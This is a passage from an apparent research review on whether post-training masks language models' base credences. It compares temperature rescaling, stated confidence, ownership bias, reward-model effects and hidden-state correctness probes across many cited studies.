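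The output also stops determining p if the model learns to tell apart questions with the same p. Suppose training teaches it which of its 60% answers are right, so that the difference in reward is +1 where A is right and −1 where A is wrong. With β = 1/3, the same credence of 60% becomes 97% on some questions and 7% on others. Both changes are improvements, since the model has gained knowledge, but an observer can now recover p from the output only if they already know the right answers.

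A very small β makes p hard to recover in practice, although the formula is still invertible in principle because the last column of the table has three different numbers. Reinforcement learning depends on answers that the model samples. Once B's probability is below one in a billion, the model will almost never produce B, so the rewards give no information about whether that probability should be one in a billion or one in a trillion. The remaining gap between the logits then depends more on how the training run went than on p.

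*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related prediction for tasks with many correct outputs. As β shrinks, the theoretical optimum approaches the base model restricted to correct outputs, with their relative probabilities intact. But a real network may be unable to represent that distribution. In that case, the paper predicts qualitatively that any gain in correctness will eventually outweigh closeness to the base model, and training will tend towards a few correct outputs or a single one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the pressure to collapse to the objective of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. The theory therefore supports the view that moderate training with a reward for correctness masks the model's credences, but it supports this view less as training becomes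 heavier or the reward includes other qualities.

### One temperature for three evaluations

Kadavath and colleagues were not surprised that their RLHF model was miscalibrated, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate predictions on the behaviour that earns the most reward. They studied it only as a quick experiment within a paper on base models. The model had been trained to be helpful and harmless, and the repair with T = 2.5 worked on three separate evaluations. A single temperature could not have done so well on all three if post-training had inflated confidence by very different amounts on different kinds of question.

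They also mention a parallel from earlier Anthropic work on gender bias, where the RLHF models' bias scores were very similar to those of a base model run at a lower temperature. In one respect this is better evidence of masking than the calibration result, because it compares post-trained models directly with a base model and doesn't require an answer key. But the bias score is an overall measure, and two models can have the same score while giving different probabilities to individual items.

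Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers has become common since their 2022 experiment. The derivation gives a reason to take the warning seriously, since longer training has much the same effect as a smaller β.

### Fitting the temperature to a base model

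Engineers normally choose T by minimising log loss on questions whose correct answers they know. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, fit T to the base model's probabilities instead, so they don't need correct answers. They run both models on the same multiple-choice questions, record the probabilities of the answer letters, and choose the T that brings the post-trained model's distribution closest to the base model's in KL divergence.

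Doing this on all questions together made the post-trained models underconfident, because of the questions on which the two models preferred different answers. Suppose the base model gives A 40% and B 60%, while the post-trained model gives A 90%. No positive temperature can bring A below 50%, so the closest fit is an infinite T, which makes the answers equally likely. Luo and colleagues state a similar general result for any answer that the post-trained model ranks first and the base model gives less than an equal share. The result always holds with two options but can fail with four, for instance if the base model's favourite is the post-trained model's close second choice. Even so, disagreements do push T upwards. When T was fitted to disagreements alone for Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, on the computer security and college chemistry questions in MMLU, it kept rising during optimisation.

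They solve this by fitting T only on questions where both models choose the same answer. For Gemma 3 12B, this lowered the average ECE over the 57 MMLU subjects from 0.237 to 0.086, slightly better than the 0.097 from a temperature fitted with correct answers. MMLU has only a small validation set for each subject, which puts the method that needs correct answers at a disadvantage. On MedMCQA, a larger set of medical questions, the two methods performed almost equally well. The ECE of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fell from 0.218 to 0.039 using the base model and to 0.041 using correct answers.

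They also tried more flexible corrections, again using the base model as the guide. Vector scaling gives each answer letter its own multiplier, and matrix scaling lets each letter's logit affect the others. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on MedMCQA, ECE was 0.041 after vector scaling and 0.044 after matrix scaling, no better than with a single temperature. At least for calibration on this benchmark, uniform sharpening seems to account for most of the error that a linear correction of the outputs could fix.

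Their most informative comparison follows one base model, Llama-3.1-8B, through three stages of post-training by the Allen Institute for AI. These are the results on MedMCQA before and after rescaling.

| Stage | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| Then DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
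| Then reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

DPO added about 0.10 to ECE, and reinforcement learning then added almost nothing. After rescaling, the Brier scores of all three models are within 0.001 of each other. Since the Brier score also reflects discrimination, DPO apparently inflated the model's confidence without making it worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, as stretching would, unless a gain in accuracy hid the loss. But the comparison starts with a model that had already gone through supervised tuning, so it can't show how much of the base model's pattern of credences survived that stage.

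Luo and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-4o. OpenAI has not released its base version, so they used small base models from other companies as guides. GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA fell from 0.212 to 0.080 with Llama-3-8B as the guide, to 0.078 with Qwen2.5-7B, and to 0.070 with Gemma-3-12B. Being able to use other companies' models is a practical advantage, as they point out, but it also weakens any inference from good calibration to recovered credences. Llama-3-8B's credences are not those of GPT-4o's base model, yet they were good enough to set the temperature. The method takes only one number from the guide, roughly how much to lower confidence overall, and many well-calibrated models could supply it.

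GPT-4o's figures offer some evidence on whether its confidence had collapsed or stretched. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so an ECE of 0.212 means an accuracy of at most 78.8%. A model with that accuracy that gave every answer the same calibrated confidence would have a Brier score of 0.167, and a somewhat less accurate model would do worse. After rescaling, GPT-4o scored about 0.150. Its original probabilities, though very high on average, must therefore have differed between questions in a way that helped separate right answers from wrong ones. This rules out complete collapse for this model on this benchmark, but it doesn't show whether the surviving differences match those of GPT-4o's base model.

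### Preference collapse

Human preference data can also produce overconfidence. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) consider pairs of responses on which people disagree. If 70% of people prefer the first response, a model that reflected their preferences would give it 70% of the pair's combined probability. Models trained with RLHF or DPO typically give it more, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. They propose that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right. Their evidence that it carries over is the overconfidence itself, which the reward for correctness could also explain.

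The mathematics of DPO shows how strong the effect can be. For each pair, DPO lowers a loss that depends on β times the change in the log odds between the two responses. If many people judge the same pair and 70% favour the first response, the loss is lowest when β times that change equals ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the log odds rise by about 8.5, which multiplies the odds by roughly 4,800. A model that started out indifferent between the two would end up giving the first response a probability of 99.98%. This is still a one-to-one function of the 70%, so somebody who knew β and the original odds could recover it. In most datasets, however, each pair has only one label, and the loss for such a pair keeps falling as the gap widens. Any information the model retains about how divided people were must then come from similar pairs with opposite labels, or from training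 that stops early.

Xiao and colleagues tested remedies on four models chosen for their poor calibration. They passed over Meta's own post-trained Llama-3.1-8B because its calibration was decent, which fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that the Llama models were affected less than others. On a mixture of questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and a science benchmark, the four models had an ECE between 0.142 and 0.201. Temperature rescaling with an answer key lowered this to between 0.060 and 0.113. The ECE of a DPO-trained Llama from the Allen Institute fell only from 0.195 to 0.113, whereas Luo and colleagues had lowered a similar model's to 0.054 on MedMCQA alone. This may be because the different parts of a mixture need different temperatures, although the two studies also used different prompts.

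Xiao and colleagues' own remedy is a further round of supervised tuning on 3,000 questions with the correct answer letters. It lowered ECE to between 0.024 and 0.065, better than rescaling for every model. The improvement is more likely to have come from the tuning's log loss, which directly rewards calibration, than from new knowledge of the subjects, as Xiao and colleagues claim, because accuracy rose by only one to four percentage points. The paper's title uses the word "restoring", but the models learned to give better probabilities from an answer key, and no step of the procedure refers to the base model. The success with only 3,000 examples suggests that the networks already carried some information about which answers were doubtful, but this information need not have been the base model's credences.

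Xiao and colleagues define a threshold, the highest accuracy that any perfectly calibrated model can reach. A model below it is in a "calibratable" regime, where it can become calibrated without losing accuracy, while a model above it is in a "non-calibratable" regime, where some miscalibration is unavoidable. They place ordinary preference-trained models in the calibratable regime and a more heavily tuned version in the non-calibratable one. The heavier tuning, which also trained the models to predict the text of the questions, raised the Allen Institute Llama's accuracy on the mixture from 62% to 83%, with an ECE of 0.090. Accuracy on a benchmark outside the mixture rose by only two points.

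The threshold is hard to determine. A model of any reasonable accuracy can reach zero ECE by giving all its answers the same confidence, equal to its accuracy, as model B did in the ten-question example. If a network could represent any distribution, no accuracy would be too high for calibration. The non-calibratable regime can therefore exist only because of limits on what a particular network can represent or learn. Xiao and colleagues leave open how to calculate those limits. The division also has no direct bearing on masking, because it concerns whether some calibrated model of a given accuracy exists, and such a model could have entirely different credences from the base model's.

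### Why a successful temperature is weak evidence

In most of these experiments, the temperature is chosen to make confidence agree with correctness, so this agreement doesn't show where the confidence came from. Berta and colleagues define post-hoc calibration as learning a correction from held-out examples with known answers, and the correction needs nothing from the classifier except its predictions. They compare such corrections, including temperature rescaling, on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset. The models include random forests and image classifiers, and none of them has an earlier, better calibrated version whose credences a correction could restore.

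Suppose post-training replaced every one of a language model's credences with a new, calibrated one, and then multiplied all the logits by 2.5. Dividing by 2.5 would repair the calibration perfectly and reveal the new credences. The base model's would be nowhere in the output. Kadavath and colleagues' plots would look the same in that case as under pure masking. (Calling the base model's probabilities at T = 1 its credences is itself a choice that some accounts of credence may not support.)

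A temperature also can't change which answer ranks first. If post-training moved the model's preference from B to A, every positive T leaves A ahead, so rescaling can't recover the base model's distribution. Such questions may be a small minority, as they were for Qwen2.5-7B on CommonsenseQA, but they are the ones on which post-training changed the most, and Luo and colleagues had to exclude questions like these to get a sensible fit. Even when the top answer stays the same, one temperature can't correct a model that has become too confident on some questions and less confident on others, as Llama did on CommonsenseQA. For the same reason, a temperature that works on one dataset may fail on another.

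For the open models, Luo and colleagues had probabilities from both the base and post-trained versions on the same questions. They could have checked how closely rescaling reproduced the base model's distribution by measuring the divergence that remained at the best temperature. Instead, they reported four measures that all compare confidence with correctness.

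## Does asking the model how sure it is recover a credence?

Developers often withhold token probabilities, so most users cannot rescale them, but anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is. Christiano's argument gives some reason to expect this to work. By his reasoning, a model with a credence of 70% in A will answer A every time, but when asked how confident it is, it should write "70%" every time, if that is the best reply. Sharpening makes the model write the same number more consistently, but doesn't necessarily raise the number. Whether the stated number matches the credence then depends largely on whether post-training rewards the model for writing 70% or 95%.

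### Three ways of asking

The most direct way to find out how sure a model is is to ask for a percentage. Researchers can also offer a verbal scale, such as "very low" to "very high", and convert the chosen phrase into a number. Kadavath and colleagues used a third method, P(True), in which they gave the model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and measured the probability the model assigned to the word "True".

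P(True) is a token probability, so sharpening can distort it as it distorts any yes/no answer. A stated percentage or phrase avoids this problem, but it is only text about confidence, and the model must have learned which text to write.

### The case for asking

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to report that post-trained models' stated confidence is often better calibrated than their answer probabilities. Tian and colleagues tested five models on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ (school science), and on all 817 questions in TruthfulQA. Token probabilities weren't available for most of the models, so they sampled ten answers to each question and used the share of the most common answer as an estimate of its probability. With their simplest prompt for stated confidence, the model gave its best guess and the probability that the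 guess was right. Each cell below gives the ECE of the sampled probability, then the ECE of the stated probability.

| | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140, 0.068 | 0.256, 0.234 | 0.451, 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078, 0.024 | 0.219, 0.201 | 0.445, 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074, 0.049 | 0.216, 0.265 | 0.432, 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089, 0.072 | 0.181, 0.204 | 0.409, 0.345 |
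| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151, 0.071 | 0.266, 0.196 | 0.405, 0.386 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated in twelve of the fifteen comparisons. Asking for four guesses, with a probability for each, usually improved calibration further. On SciQ, this method lowered ChatGPT's ECE to 0.065 and GPT-4's to 0.056.

Most of this improvement was in the general level of confidence. Once temperature rescaling had corrected that level, stated confidence was hardly more informative than sampled probabilities. After rescaling, ChatGPT's Brier score on SciQ was 0.223 for sampled probabilities, 0.214 for stated confidence with one guess and 0.209 with four guesses. On TriviaQA, the three scores were 0.142, 0.138 and 0.144.

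TruthfulQA looks like an exception, since GPT-4's rescaled Brier score there was 0.362 for sampled probabilities and 0.227 for stated confidence. But an answer that appears in all ten samples gets an estimated probability of exactly 100%, which no temperature can lower unless the researcher first trims it slightly. The true probability may have been 99% or 99.99%, and the estimate loses that difference, which could have helped in rescaling. The Claude models had a further handicap because Tian and colleagues kept a default setting that samples only from the likeliest tokens, up to a total probability of 70%. With this setting, a model that gives an answer's first token a probability of 70% will always produce that token.

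Llama 2 was the only model with openly available weights, and its results were mixed. Stated confidence had a lower ECE on all three datasets, but on TriviaQA the rescaled Brier score worsened from 0.156 to 0.186. Tian and colleagues also measured a model's average accuracy as it skips more and more of the questions it is least sure about. That score fell from 0.865 to 0.793 on TriviaQA and from 0.707 to 0.648 on SciQ, so on those two datasets stated confidence was a worse guide to which answers were right, despite its lower ECE. The score rose on TruthfulQA.

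Calibration also depended on how the model was asked for its confidence. ChatGPT's expected calibration error (ECE) on SciQ was 0.340 when it gave its answer first and its confidence in a second turn, compared with 0.234 when it gave both in one turn. Anyone who takes stated confidence as the model's credence therefore has to decide which prompt elicits it. Tian and colleagues did not ask any base model for its confidence, so their results concern two ways of reading a post-trained model and don't show how either relates to the credences before post-training.

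### Asking base models too

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the same prompts to ask the base and post-trained versions of their six models how confident they were in each of the four options of every MMLU question, taken separately. The table below shows the average ECEs. The last two rows differ in whether the prompt presented the option as the model's own answer or the user's.

| | P(True) | Percentage | Verbal scale |
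|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 0.272 | 0.548 | 0.453 |
| Post-trained, chat format, model's answer | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Post-trained, chat format, user's answer | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

Every post-trained model was worse calibrated than its base version under all three methods, both with a plain prompt and with the option presented as the model's own answer. This doesn't contradict Tian and colleagues, who compared stated confidence with answer probabilities in the same post-trained model. They also asked about a model's best guess, whereas three quarters of the options in this experiment were wrong, so a model had to assign low numbers to do well.

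Because exactly one option in four is right, a model that gave every option 100% would have an ECE of 0.75. In the chat format, Gemma 3 4B's percentages had an ECE of 0.713, so it gave nearly 100% to almost any option presented as its own answer. A model that gave every option 25% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. The base models' percentages had an average Brier score of 0.342, much worse than always answering 25%. Base models are therefore mostly bad at stating percentages, although the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, had an ECE of 0.173. If a post-trained model states percentages well, it probably learned at least part of that ability in post-training.

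P(True) gives a more favourable but partly misleading picture of base models. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had an excellent ECE of 0.021, but its Brier score was 0.188, the same as for the constant guess, so its judgements were calibrated but barely distinguished right options from wrong ones. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a similar ECE, 0.027, but its Brier score of 0.099 shows that its judgements did distinguish them. It is one of the few models here whose P(True) could count as a set of credences that post-training might have masked.

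### The same answer, from the model or from the user

The last two rows of the table come from an experiment on what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call ownership bias. In one condition, the user asked the question, one of the four options appeared as the assistant's reply, and the user then asked how confident the model was that "your answer" was correct. In the other, the user's message contained both the question and the same option, and the user asked about "the answer". The model had not chosen the option in either condition.

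Models were more confident in an option when it was presented as their own. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for the verbal scale. It varied greatly between models. On the verbal scale, confidence rose by 46 points for Qwen3 30B and by 2.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. The effect also appeared on grade-school mathematics, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without listed options, where it averaged 7.5 to 19.6 points. For GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model tested, the differences on MMLU were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points for the three methods in the same order.

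Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When researchers asked about each option separately, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, if the options were presented as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% if they were presented as the user's. A total of 315% means an average of 79% per option. The probabilities of the answer letters can't have this problem because they share a fixed total, while separate replies can add up to more than 100%.

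Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats its own generation process as reliable, and so takes an answer in its own turn as a sign that it was confident. The opposite bias was also plausible, since models are known to defer to users. The two prompts differed slightly in wording as well as in who gave the answer, and the wording may account for part of the effect. But the question, the option and the network's weights were the same in both conditions, so at least one of the two numbers must reflect something other than the model's confidence in that option.

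The results for Llama 3.1 70B are the best evidence for masking in this experiment. When the options were presented as the model's own, its P(True) had an ECE of 0.113 and a Brier score of 0.183. Moving them into the user's message lowered these to 0.022 and 0.116, close to the base model's 0.027 and 0.099. So post-training had not removed the ability to tell right options from wrong ones, and changing the prompt brought most of it back. These scores are averages over all the options, however, so the two sets of judgements could still differ on many individual questions. Gemma 3 4B showed no such recovery, with its ECE falling only from 0.655 to 0.403.

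### Rewards for confident wording

The reward models used for preference training may be one cause of inflated stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores to pairs of responses from a standard test of reward models. The reward models consistently preferred a response with a high score (7 to 10) to the identical response with a low score (0 to 3), even when it was the worse response of its pair. When the better response had a low score and the worse response a high one, the models picked the worse response far more often than without the scores.

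Leng and colleagues then trained an instruction-tuned Llama3-8B with reinforcement learning and tested its stated confidence on six datasets. Ordinary training had little consistent effect. When the model answered without reasoning first, its expected calibration error fell on four of the six datasets, although the paper describes a general loss of calibration. The lack of a consistent effect makes sense because the ordinary training prompts didn't ask for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias had little chance to affect the model's stated confidence.

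In another version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked the model to state its confidence. Its average AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51, so by the end its stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA it was right 77.5% of the time with an ECE of 0.222, so it must have claimed close to 100% confidence on nearly every question. But its stated confidence was already poor before any reinforcement learning. When it answered directly, it got only 12% of the grade-school mathematics problems right while claiming about 98% confidence on average.

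The proposed remedies change the reward. In one of them, the model receives

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5),

where r is the reward for the answer alone, m is a running average of such rewards, and s is the stated confidence, scaled from 0 to 1. High confidence now pays when the answer is better than average and costs something when it is worse. This is not a proper scoring rule. The reward is linear in s, so a model that expects its answer to be even slightly better than average does best to claim 100%.

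Even so, this remedy reduced the ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.208 in the instruction-tuned model to 0.046. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.589 to 0.584. The training had lowered the model's stated confidence to about the right level without making it any better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Components that raise stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of the network that produce inflated confidence ratings. They studied Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. They measured the tendency towards high ratings by subtracting the average logit of six low numbers from that of six high ones.

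For questions a model had got wrong, the researchers replaced its answer with the correct one and kept the cases where its tendency towards high ratings dropped sharply. They then estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the drop. In both models, a small group of components in the middle and late layers accounted for most of it, and these were largely the same across three sets of questions. Cutting about 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the tendency.

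To correct the ratings, Zhao and colleagues computed the average change in the output of the ten most important components when they swapped the answer. They then added a fraction α of that change whenever the model rated its confidence, which lowered the rating. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama's ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.020 and Qwen's from 0.492 to 0.111. ECE fell less on MMLU, from 0.171 to 0.074 for Llama and from 0.281 to 0.188 for Qwen.

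These results fit one form of masking, in which post-training adds a roughly constant upward bias to a more sensible estimate. If so, removing the bias should reveal an estimate that varies usefully from question to question. The Brier scores offer limited support for this. Llama's score on PopQA improved from 0.495 to 0.146 at α = 0.5, but raising α to 0.6 worsened it to 0.161 while ECE kept falling. Qwen's best score on MMLU was 0.263, worse than the 0.234 it would have scored by stating its overall accuracy, 62.5%, for every question.

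A further control tested whether these components respond to the truth of an answer. In one example, Qwen had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. Zhao and colleagues replaced this with "politician", which is correct, or with "priest" or "board game". On average, each kind of substitution lowered the tendency towards high ratings by about the same amount. The researchers conclude that the model is confident in the answer it gave rather than in the correct one.

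Some drop would also be expected if the ratings reflected a credence, because a model that prefers "architect" should have less confidence in any alternative, including the right one. It is more telling that the kind of substitute made so little difference. Unrelated answers such as "board game" lowered the logit measure by 8.7 on average, plausible wrong ones by 7.7 and correct ones by 8.5. With a graded credence, the drops for "priest" and "board game" should have differed more, and the drop for the correct answer should not have been so close to the drop for an absurd one, unless the ratings had already reached a floor.

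This study tested only post-trained models, so it can't show whether post-training created these components. Leng and colleagues' instruction-tuned model and the base models' inflated percentages suggest that at least part of the tendency to overstate confidence predates preference training. The intervention could also have worked without a hidden estimate in the model. A standard two-parameter correction, fitted to Llama's stated numbers with an answer key, reached an ECE of 0.008 on PopQA without changing the network.

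### Imitating a calibrated speaker

A post-trained model that states well calibrated percentages may have learned to do so without using anything like the base model's credence. A base model asked for a percentage predicts what number would come next in such a text, which depends on how people write about their confidence. Post-training can then teach the model to answer differently. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite 2022 work in which Stephanie Lin and colleagues trained a model to state probabilities that matched its accuracy well. They also cite the suggestion by Miao Xiong and colleagues that overconfident models may be copying how people express certainty.

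Training can easily change the confidence a model states. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, began with the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.554. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other questions, counted how many were right, and trained the model to state a confidence based on that count. On new questions, its AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same confidence levels shuffled between questions scored only 0.501, so the gain didn't come from learning the format.

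The planned version of this experiment failed because it used only questions whose most common answer was right. Nearly all the training examples therefore had high confidence, and the model learned to always state high confidence. The successful version was an unplanned follow-up on one model, and it lowered that model's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. The trained model also almost always stated either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%, so it could sort answers into two groups but had not learned a graded confidence.

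Cacioli reads his own and related work, including that of Zhao and colleagues, as evidence of a readout failure, in which the network contains better information about its answers than its stated confidence reflects. This is close to the masking hypothesis, and the small amount of training needed makes it plausible. Other researchers have found that accuracy and stated confidence follow separate directions in the hidden states. But the information Cacioli describes is about whether the post-trained model will answer correctly. The training targets came from that model's own samples and an answer key, and Cacioli says the result doesn't show any change in the model's underlying capacity to judge itself.

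A model could reach this level of discrimination by judging only the topic of each question. For example, it might get 90% of 1,000 questions about capital cities right and 40% of 1,000 questions about the birthplaces of minor footballers, and state 90% confidence for every question of the first kind and 40% for every question of the second. Its ECE would be zero and its AUROC would be 0.77, about the same as that of Cacioli's trained model. Yet its base version might have given 99% to its answer about one capital and 55% to its answer about another, while the trained model would state 90% for both.

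Something similar may have happened on TruthfulQA, where Tian and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose much less confident phrases than on the other two sets of questions. The models may have been less certain of their answers, or they may have learned to be cautious with all questions about popular misconceptions, since such questions are easy to recognise.

To rule out imitation, a researcher would have to show that stated confidence follows the base model's probabilities among questions on the same topic. Questions that the base model gets confidently wrong would be the most useful, because a model that had only learned to sound calibrated would not be expected to reproduce the base model's particular errors.

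## Do the hidden states still show how likely an answer is to be right?

A model's statements about its confidence depend on what it has learned to write, so many researchers look for confidence in its hidden states instead. They usually train a correctness probe, which predicts from a hidden state whether the model's answer is right. These probes often give much better estimates than the model's stated confidence. It is less clear whether a probe detects a credence the model already has or produces one itself.

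### Building a correctness probe

The researcher first runs the network on a few thousand questions and saves the hidden state at one layer and one token position, such as the last token before the answer. Comparing each answer with an answer key gives a label, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The researcher then fits a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

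p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

Fitting means choosing the weights w and the constant b that minimize log loss on these questions, usually with a penalty on large weights. The network itself doesn't change. Validation questions help to choose the layer, and a final set of new questions tests the result.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-14B, a post-trained model that reasons before answering, was asked to name the first UK city to be a European City of Culture. It answered York with a stated confidence of 85%, but the right answer is Glasgow. Just before the answer, the weighted sum was about 0.69, so the probe gave York a 67% chance of being right.

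A probe trained with log loss tends to be calibrated on questions like those in its training set, whatever the hidden states contain. Even if they contained nothing useful, the best fit would give every answer a probability equal to the average accuracy, and its ECE would be near zero. Comparing the ECE of a probe with that of stated confidence therefore favours the probe, because it was trained on answers labelled right or wrong. AUROC and results on unfamiliar kinds of question are more informative.

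### Probes and stated confidence compared

Xi and colleagues fitted their probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and tested it, without refitting, on other question sets. These are the results for Qwen3-14B.

| | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
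| Natural Questions | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 0.045 | 0.398 | 0.638 | 0.864 |

On TriviaQA, the answer key can explain the probe's lower ECE. When Xi and colleagues used the same kind of key to recalibrate the stated numbers with isotonic regression, the ECE fell to 0.013. But isotonic regression preserves the order of the numbers, so it can't improve the ranking. The remapping also transferred badly to three other sets of factual questions, including one where the model was right only 6.6% of the time. Across the three sets, the remapped numbers had an average ECE of 0.274, against 0.056 for the probe. Accuracy fell by 46 points between TriviaQA and EntityQuestions, and the probe's average probability fell with it.

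On MATH-500, a set of math problems, the probe still ranked answers well, but its probabilities were far too low. They averaged roughly 55%, while the model was right 94% of the time.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, found similar advantages for probes over stated confidence in five instruction-tuned models. Probes applied after the model had answered had an ECE lower by 0.17 on factual questions, 0.18 on logic and 0.06 on mathematics, and an AUROC higher by 0.10, 0.15 and 0.07 respectively.

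In forecasting, the gain in ranking can disappear. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained further with reinforcement learning to predict news events. Their preferred probe is more complex than a logistic regression on one hidden state, because it projects every state in the prompt and reasoning onto two learned sets of 64 directions. It then multiplies each result from one set by each result from the other and averages the 4,096 products over all tokens before the final linear step.

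On 3,020 forecasts, the probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Forecasts that the model gave a 93% chance came true 70% of the time, and those it gave a 75% chance came true 44% of the time. But the probe and the stated confidence ranked the forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better only in the scale of its numbers, and recalibrating the stated confidence might have removed that advantage.

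The results were more favourable to the probes in two tests on GLM models, which had no special forecasting training. ECE fell from 0.287 to 0.054 for GLM-4.7-Flash and from 0.255 to 0.102 for GLM-4.5-Air, and AUROC rose by about 0.1 for both. The reasoning sometimes contained a draft answer or a stated probability, which the probe could have used. After these cases were removed, the AUROC gain remained clear for GLM-4.5-Air, but for GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055, with an interval that included zero.

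### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

If hidden states predict accuracy better than the stated confidence does, the network may represent accuracy and stated confidence separately. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, examined this most closely in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. They sampled 50 answers to each question and fitted a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict the share of correct answers. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate itself without answering. On new questions, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

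A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Here the cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude, as Cacioli does, that poor stated confidence is a readout failure and not a lack of information. They then used an accuracy probe to decide how far to push the hidden states along the confidence direction for each question. On mathematics problems, this lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

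The near-zero cosine is less striking than it sounds, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. Two probes with perpendicular weights can also make correlated predictions if the features they use tend to occur together. Miao and Ungar checked for this by comparing sets of several directions, and found that the strongest correlation in any layer was 0.40. So accuracy and stated confidence were only weakly related in this network. The network is a base model, so post-training did not create the separation. The weak relation is also unsurprising, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that most base models are bad at stating percentages.

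Miao and Ungar found that the hidden-state directions for stated confidence and accuracy can be opposed, not just weakly related. They computed each direction as the average difference between states where that quantity was high and states where it was low. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating, but fell as low as −0.63 when it asked for a rating and a solution. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning, but they recorded the states at the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason, so the request for both tasks must have been enough to produce it.

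Miao and Ungar had base and post-trained versions of three models, but they did not compare accuracy probes between the versions. They found a confidence direction in each base model's hidden states, using prompts that told the model to be more or less cautious, and added multiples of it to the hidden states of the post-trained version. Average stated confidence ranged from 39% to 99% for Qwen and from 11% to 96% for Llama, depending on the size and sign of the multiple. The direction from the base model therefore still affected how confident replies sounded after post-training. Because the prompts varied only how cautious the model was told to be, this result is not evidence about its credences in particular answers.

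### Equal calibration, unequal discrimination

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three signals in five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The first was stated confidence, given as one of five verbal labels, and the second was agreement among ten sampled answers. The third came from a probe they trained on the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether the model's sampled answers would disagree more than usual. Unlike a correctness probe, it was trained on labels from the model's own behaviour, which required no answer key.

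After recalibration, 842 questions had all three signals. The models answered 28% of them correctly, so the table includes a constant forecast of 28% for comparison. Resolution is the average squared difference between each confidence group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is higher when accuracy varies more between groups.

| | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
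| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |
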